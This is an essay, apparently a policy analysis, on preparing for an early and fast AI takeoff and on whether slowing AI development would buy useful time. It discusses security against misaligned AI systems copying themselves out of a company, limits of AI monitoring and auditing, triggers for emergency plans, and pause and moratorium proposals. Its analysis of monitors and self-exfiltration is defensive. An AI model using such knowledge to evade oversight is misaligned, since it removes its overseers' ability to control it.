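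Abilities may also change without gradual warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that a model's relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the model gets larger.

Even a measurement that works can reach outsiders too late. The August report covered models that Anthropic had on July 15. Its public version stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

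On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this possibility sixteen weeks after the date in question. That delay would matter little in a five-year takeoff, but in a six-month takeoff it would use up more than half of the time available to adjust before anyone had begun to respond.

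### Three tests for a preparation

If warnings are likely to be late or unclear, a preparation for the early-and-fast case should meet three conditions:

- **It is ready before takeoff begins.** A short takeoff leaves little time to finish it.
- **It works without much later adjustment.** People will have little time to correct it, and they have to design it before they know what the most capable systems will be like.
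- **It costs little if AI comes late.** Even forecasters who expect AI soon give later dates some weight, and the link between arrival and speed makes a late, slow takeoff more likely as well.

Few measures are easily cheap, quick to put in place, and reliable under pressure all at once. The cheap, quick ones are often promises or documents, and people may have to work out what they mean in practice during the takeoff itself, while measures that work reliably under pressure often take years and a large staff. An expensive measure can still be worthwhile if it would do a great deal of good when advanced AI arrives early and takeoff is fast.

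### Security and tested safety techniques

Good computer security makes it harder for thieves to steal a model and for a misaligned AI system to copy itself out of the company. Locks on hardware, limits on who can access a model, and checks on outgoing data help whatever training method produced the model, so they need relatively little adjustment. They are also useful if advanced AI arrives late, since companies have valuable secrets to protect in any case. But security may not be ready in time, because secure buildings, specialized hardware and vetted staff can take years to assemble. In *AI 2027*, the leading company could withstand criminal hacking groups and disloyal insiders by this stage, but in August the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents. Anthropic gave better security as a reason for delaying its next large training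 run. These lead times are a reason to start work on security immediately, even for planners who expect AI late.

Safety techniques are harder to prepare because they have to work on systems that don't exist yet. Anthropic's figures on monitoring its own agents, also reported by IT之家, show how much a technique might have to change. One monitor checks actions before they happen. In August it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another examines finished work, flags about 100,000 records a week, and passes only the 50 or so most serious to a person, so people look at about one flagged record in 2,000. If AI activity grew tenfold during takeoff and the company had no more reviewers, they would look at one in 20,000, and AI would decide which ones.

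Britain's AI Security Institute has tracked the conditions that such monitoring depends on, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A technique tested only on today's models may therefore fail the adjustment test even if it works well now. Researchers can partly check this in advance by trying the technique on a series of increasingly capable models and seeing how quickly its performance falls.

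A finding of low risk can also go out of date. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its July models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

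Their review was fairly brief, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and appeared under terms that let the company veto publication. Even so, its reasoning matters for any short takeoff. If people are safe because AI is not yet capable of great harm, that safety ends when AI becomes capable of it. If a company reviews its models every six months and takeoff lasts eight months, the last reassuring review before takeoff could be half a year old before anyone repeats it, and AI could become capable of great harm in that time. A safety argument based on safeguards would also need testing again as models improved, but it would not fail just because the models had improved.

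### Emergency plans and triggers

A company or government can write an emergency plan in weeks. The plan can specify who may halt a training run, who takes over if that person is unreachable, how to cut an AI system off from the internet, and which officials to call. If advanced AI comes late, the organization loses little beyond the effort of keeping the plan current. The plan will need fewer updates if it is triggered by effects, such as an AI agent running copies of itself outside the company's control, rather than by details of how a particular model works.

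People learn whether such a plan works mostly by practicing it. The most extensive published exercise is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants act for governments and AI companies as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Races between players tended to make the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them hold. Computer security was critical, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game dramatically.

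These findings only weakly support preparing security and agreements early. The exercise designers decided how fast AI would advance and what players could do, and people take risks in a game that they might not take in office. Exercises are better evidence about a particular plan than about how governments will behave. For example, if an official spends the first hour finding out who has the authority to act, the plan has a gap, even if the scenario is unrealistic.

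Plans also need an agreed trigger, or people may spend much of a short takeoff arguing about whether it has begun. Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research is one such trigger, and the dispute over the July models shows how it can fail. Suppose the threshold is twice the earlier rate of progress. METR's estimate of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) implies a roughly 40% chance that the true figure is above two. A rule requiring action once the company is confident it has crossed the threshold would not trigger action in this case, but a rule requiring action unless the company can show it has *not* crossed the threshold would.

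The relative costs of the two possible mistakes help to decide between these rules. If *H* is the harm from missing a real crossing and *C* is the cost of a false alarm, it is worth acting when the chance of a crossing is above:

*C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a missed crossing is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is one third, so a 40% chance of a crossing is enough. If it is nine times as bad, a 10% chance is enough. A fast takeoff raises *H*, the harm from a missed crossing, because people have less time to recover from missing the signal. Triggers for the early-and-fast case should therefore require less certainty. The first responses should also be ones that lower *C*, the harm from a false alarm, such as extra monitoring or an immediate outside review.

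A trigger is also more useful if a company can't easily change it alone. Anthropic's August report lists a new threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to its safety policy. The new threshold may be better, since people write better definitions as they learn more. But revising a threshold just as AI approaches it leaves outsiders unsure whether anything would ever count as crossing it.

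### Auditors and channels between governments

Outside auditors can make both measurements and triggers more credible if they already have access when takeoff begins. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents inside the companies. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic went further in October. It gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space, and kept no veto over publishing their risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact confidential details, and did so heavily in the assessment that METR published in November.

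This arrangement passes all three tests fairly well. The staff are already there, they can investigate new problems as they appear, and six people cost a large company almost nothing. The redactions limit how much they can warn others, but METR may say when it has had to leave out something important.

The US government is trying to get other companies to adopt a version of this. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made voluntary commitments to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

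The commitments cost little, and their deadlines are early enough to matter even if takeoff begins in 2027, so they pass on cost and readiness. But they may need a lot of adjustment. METR needed eleven weeks for one question at one company, and it already knew the subject well, so new auditors at six companies might not produce useful findings until spring. They will also start a month before the standards are due. Cotra thinks people talk about auditing as if the science were more advanced than it is, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. An auditor can check that a company has a monitor and that someone reads its alerts, but whether the monitor would catch a system much more capable than today's is a research question.

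Governments can also quickly set up lines of communication with each other. A permanent line for reporting AI incidents needs trained officials at both ends and an agreement on what to report, and it costs very little to keep open for twenty years. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages traveled. In a short takeoff, there might not be time to set up a line between the first crisis and the next.

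Officials at both ends also need a way to check each other's claims, and that takes longer to prepare. Ord gives an example from the Cold War, when the two powers wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers and each needed proof that the other had done so. Someone eventually thought of sawing the planes in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks people find ideas like this only after working on a problem for a long time, and that many who call an AI agreement impossible to verify have spent less than a day on it. His own suggestions include chips that report their location, physical inspections, and both countries destroying equal amounts of computing power. Engineers could develop and test some of these before any government wants an agreement. Methods built around today's chips may be useless by 2040, but inspection procedures and existing relationships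 between the two sides' technical staff would probably stay useful for longer.

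## Whether slowing AI development would buy useful time

Many useful preparations take longer than an early, fast takeoff would allow. Slowing AI development would help only if it added time at a stage when people could use it. A badly timed delay could shorten takeoff, which is one reason some people argued in 2023 that building AGI soon was the safest course.

### The 2023 case for arriving early and going slowly

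OpenAI gave little explanation for preferring short timelines with slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning. On this account, slow, continuous takeoff is safer than sudden takeoff and more likely if AI comes early. Time during takeoff is also more valuable than time before it, so people can gain by giving up some time before takeoff to get more during it.

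Part of the safety argument is that researchers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. This works best if each generation is a modest step beyond the last, so continuity is valuable, according to the post, even when takeoff is fairly quick. The approach also requires AI's safety research to be much easier to check than to do. One commenter doubted that people could still judge an AI system properly once it was smarter than they were.

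The post gives two main reasons why early arrival should make takeoff slower. First, developers could coordinate more easily in 2023 than they probably could later, because there were only a handful of leading companies, all Western, and most took the risks seriously. Second, as Altman points out, there was less of a compute overhang, or unused computing power, than there might be later. The overhang could grow because of a breakthrough in chips, a rush of investment, or a ban on large training runs while chip factories kept working. A leading company might therefore do well to use up the overhang, even if AGI then came sooner.

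The first reason looks weaker now. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They also said the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

*Are short timelines actually bad?* lists avoiding a race with China as a reason to hurry. If the boom in language models had come ten years later, China might have been a bigger participant, and agreements between countries are much harder to reach than agreements within one. The post still leaned against speeding up AI in 2023. One commenter preferred long timelines with a fast takeoff, the opposite of OpenAI's choice, because researchers would have more time to solve the technical problem and competitors would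 have less time to push each other into releasing unsafe systems. Another replied that a slow takeoff would also produce warnings, which could improve regulation and reduce the pressure to release unsafe systems.

A more basic objection is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A commenter on the first post answered by comparing two possible worlds. If the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, hurrying lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. If overhangs matter a great deal and alignment is only tricky, hurrying raises it from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, hurrying gives an average chance of 25%, compared with 3% for not hurrying. On these figures, hurrying is better as long as it raises the chance in the second world above 6%. But if hurrying left less time for safety research and so lowered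 the chance in the second world too, it would be worse in both.

### Learning that AGI will come early and making it come early

On this argument, early arrival makes slow takeoff more likely, while in Davidson's simulations and the AI Futures Model, early arrival is associated with fast takeoff. Both can be right, because learning that AGI will come early is different from making it come early. Learning that it will come early would suggest that AGI is easy to build, which is a reason to expect fast takeoff, but rushing development does not make AGI easier to build.

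In Davidson's model, a low compute requirement both brings AGI sooner and shortens takeoff. Signs that AGI will arrive early are therefore evidence that the requirement is low. A company that doubles its spending also brings the date forward, but this doesn't change the requirement, and neither does delaying development.

Suppose AGI is either easy, arriving in 2030 after a two-year takeoff, or hard, arriving in 2040 after a five-year takeoff. If it is easy, a three-year delay moves its arrival to 2033, but takeoff still lasts about two years. A government might expect the delay to add almost a year to takeoff if it saw that takeoff is 0.3 years longer for each extra year before arrival between the two worlds, and mistook this correlation for cause and effect.

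If AGI arrives late because governments slowed its development, the delay doesn't show that AGI was hard to build, so planners shouldn't count on the slower takeoff that would otherwise tend to accompany a late arrival.

Hurrying or delaying AI development can still change takeoff speed by changing how many more chips developers can put to use once takeoff starts. In Davidson's simple calculation, takeoff is longer if developers already use as large a share of the world's chips as they can. Reaching that limit early therefore slows the takeoff that follows, consistent with the 2023 argument. Pausing large training runs while factories keep making chips speeds it up. But if AGI is easier to build, the gap tends to be smaller, and this has a larger effect in the calculation. Someone who learns only that AGI will come early should therefore still expect a faster takeoff.

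Davidson found that the link reverses when the compute requirement is held fixed. That is a separate matter, because the reversal comes from differences in the gap and not from anyone's decision to hurry or wait.

### Time gained now and time lost later

An extra year before takeoff mostly helps governments, which can spend it passing laws, securing data centers and training inspectors. Safety researchers would gain more from an extra year during takeoff, when they could use much more capable systems as assistants.

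In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that developing AI safely depends on three abilities. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast danger, and capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Restraint alone only postpones the danger, so a delay is most valuable when people use it to improve the other two.

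A pause before takeoff can also leave less time later, because some progress continues during the pause and developers can use it all at once afterwards. A commenter on the 2023 post guessed that algorithms and hardware contribute about equally to AI progress. If so, and if chips keep improving during a six-month pause on algorithm work, three months' worth of the usual progress would still build up. People would then have six more months with today's AI but three fewer with more capable AI.

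More generally, suppose a pause lasts *D* months and developers can later recover a fraction *f* of the progress it prevented. People gain *D* months now and lose *fD* months later. If a later month is worth *v* times as much as one now, the pause is worthwhile when:

*v* < 1/*f*

With *f* at one half, a pause is worthwhile only if a later month is worth less than two months now. Another commenter guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now. If so, the six-month pause would lose the equivalent of 30 months to gain six. A pause would then be worthwhile only if developers could recover less than a tenth of the lost progress.

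Governments could lower *f* by limiting chip production as well as training. One commenter thought this would be easier than restraining software research, because chipmaking relies on a fragile supply chain across several countries, and a few participants could slow everyone. Without such limits, computing power could build up during a long pause. Kokotajlo doubts that late arrival means slow takeoff because of this kind of build-up. Developers might also miss some safety lessons during a pause, since they often learn how AI can go wrong while trying to improve it.

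A delay during takeoff adds time when it is likely to be most useful, but it is hard to arrange quickly enough. If takeoff would last six months and governments need four to agree on a rule, they can slow only the last two. To slow more of it, they would need to agree beforehand on the rule and on how to tell when it should apply.

### What Anthropic's six-week delay changed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers should slow progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also warned that developing AI too slowly would deprive people of benefits such as cures for major diseases. On November 30 he followed this with specific steps in a new essay, which he presented as a second part, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz,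 2026).

One step was to delay pretraining the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No incident had prompted the decision.

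The AI Futures Project estimated that this six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that Anthropic isn't stopping its research, so its researchers can keep looking for better algorithms while the large run waits and use whatever they find when it starts in January. The company mostly loses some weeks of help from the next model.

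Lifland thought the estimate slightly too low, but critics have mostly complained that Anthropic is doing too little, without disputing the calculation. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post objected to calling the change just a delay, because Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could slow research itself, which an estimate of the pretraining delay alone would not include.

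Amodei called the six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company can give up a good part of its lead with little effect on when AI becomes dangerous. Six weeks could also be enough to fix particular security weaknesses before there is a more valuable model to steal.

The other step was a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use the model for research on improving later models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes making such speed limits part of US law, to keep AI from building its own successors without human understanding. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

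In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much such waiting periods would postpone superintelligence. The table shows their results alongside Lifland's for two earlier milestones.

| Wait before using a new model for research | Superhuman AI researcher | Expert-dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
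| 60 days | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in an AI model, which would cause a longer delay than a looser rule.

The effect exceeds a single wait because each generation of AI helps make the next. Suppose AI does all the research, its speed is proportional to the ability of the model doing it, and companies must use models that are *L* months old. If ability would grow at rate *k* without the rule, it grows at a lower rate *g* with the rule:

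*g* = *k* × e^(−*gL*)

For a two-month wait, this gives:

| Time for ability to double without the wait | With the wait | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 5 → 10 months |
| 4 months | 5.2 months | 20 → 26 months |
| 12 months | 13.3 months | 60 → 67 months |

The wait adds five to seven months in every row, but it doubles the length of the fastest takeoff and lengthens the slowest by only about a tenth. A waiting period therefore makes the largest proportional difference when people would otherwise have the least time to adjust. The calculation overstates the gain because human researchers keep working during the wait. Gould and Bostock also point out that companies can use their last approved model, which is only slightly behind the new one.

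Even so, four months is much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had likened the September plan to slowing to 50 when the driver needed to stop, and now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. If superintelligence were six generations of models away, the 14-day waits would delay it by only 84 days, even if all other work stopped during them.

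### Larger slowdowns within one country

Limiting the computing power used for research would slow progress more directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and move much of it from capabilities research to safety work and serving customers. In their illustration, the share used for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of rapid, AI-driven progress by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that it should be used to set up a more lasting agreement.

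A cap on AI R&D compute takes effect as soon as companies reassign their chips, whereas a waiting period before deployment has more effect as companies rely more heavily on new models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the AI Futures Project researchers elifland and romeo (2026) slightly favor caps but think a combination would be best if it were politically possible. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post by annawang (2026), recommends restricting how companies use new models instead of when they train them, because better algorithms accumulate while training is delayed. A company would file a digital fingerprint of a model with an auditor and could then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90.

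All such rules depend on knowing what companies do with their chips. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could obey a waiting period on the computers that auditors monitor while breaking it on others. In supplements to the compute proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) acknowledge that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%.

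The main political objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States' real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, not a lead of a few months in research. As AI does more of the research, that computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments. Parrack considers that this advantage could fail if China pooled its chips when American companies couldn't, if export controls broke down, or if the United States misjudged its lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slowing US companies would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less capable.

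These replies support a slowdown of limited length. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. He considers stopping development neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and its benefits are great. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions but doubts that good management and moderate caution will be enough. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so any adequate plan probably needs China's agreement.

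In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that a full pause would be a blunder because the country that paused could resume in a worse position. He thinks it more sensible to adjust the speed of development to how well institutions are coping, but says nobody has settled what this would mean in practice. Until someone does, supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver, and politicians who suddenly want to slow AI down may adopt a flawed rule.

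### Plan A and a moratorium

The most detailed proposal for a long delay is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends what the group calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and humanity postpones superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say in their launch post that superintelligence would have arrived in the scenario in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments, so the agreement delays it by ten years.

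Under Plan A, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies in different countries catch up with the leaders. Openness lets governments see what others are doing and enforce limits. It should also prevent a small group from controlling the only superintelligent systems. The countries deliberately accept that each could destroy the others' computing power. This deterrent, called "mutually assured compute destruction", is modeled on nuclear deterrence.

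If the agreement breaks down, any country with enough hidden chips could start from the latest results, because research is public and many companies are near the frontier. Inspectors would need to find secret computing centers as well as check known ones, and an error that hardly matters in a one-year domestic slowdown could add up over ten years of secret research. Threatening to destroy computing power deters cheating only if whoever makes the threat can tell who is cheating and where the chips are.

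The AI Futures Project recommends the plan but does not expect governments to adopt it. The plan's schedule may also be too late. If the November forecasts are right, expert-dominating AI may well arrive before 2028, so an agreement in 2029 would come after much of the takeoff it was meant to slow. The AI Futures Project wants governments to act soon because it doesn't know how much time remains.

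Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause suggests that development will resume automatically, whereas a moratorium would stay in place until people made a convincing case for lifting it. He thinks superintelligence needs both evidence that it is safe and the consent of much of the world. He notes that even a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths.

He hasn't decided what a moratorium should prohibit. It might cap AI capabilities, limit how much they improve each year, or restrict how much computing power companies use to have AI improve AI. Capabilities are hard to measure when tests miss important skills, and an annual limit also requires officials to agree on a unit of progress. Computing power is easier to count, but better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount.

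Ord acknowledges that a moratorium could backfire. The public or industry might turn against it, chips could accumulate, and many developers could advance to just below the limit, ready to race as soon as the moratorium ended. Takeoff would then start with more competitors and more computing power. But a ban that lasted could come to seem normal and discourage investors from betting on its end. If chips did accumulate, governments could extend the restrictions to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. Ord also thinks moral norms could help enforce the ban, since fear of inspectors isn't what keeps most scientists from cloning people.

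His hope for an agreement between the United States and China depends partly on AI progressing gradually. He expects leaders to see for themselves, as AI becomes more capable, that it threatens their families and countries. He also thinks each side would have reason to fear a preemptive attack if it came close to a technology that could disarm the other. An early, fast takeoff might give leaders only months to recognize the danger and agree on a response, and they might have to negotiate before seeing the evidence that would persuade them.

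Lifland therefore recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Under this plan, the United States would slow down without waiting for a treaty, but its lead would shrink during the talks. The government would need to decide in advance how much of that lead it was willing to give up.
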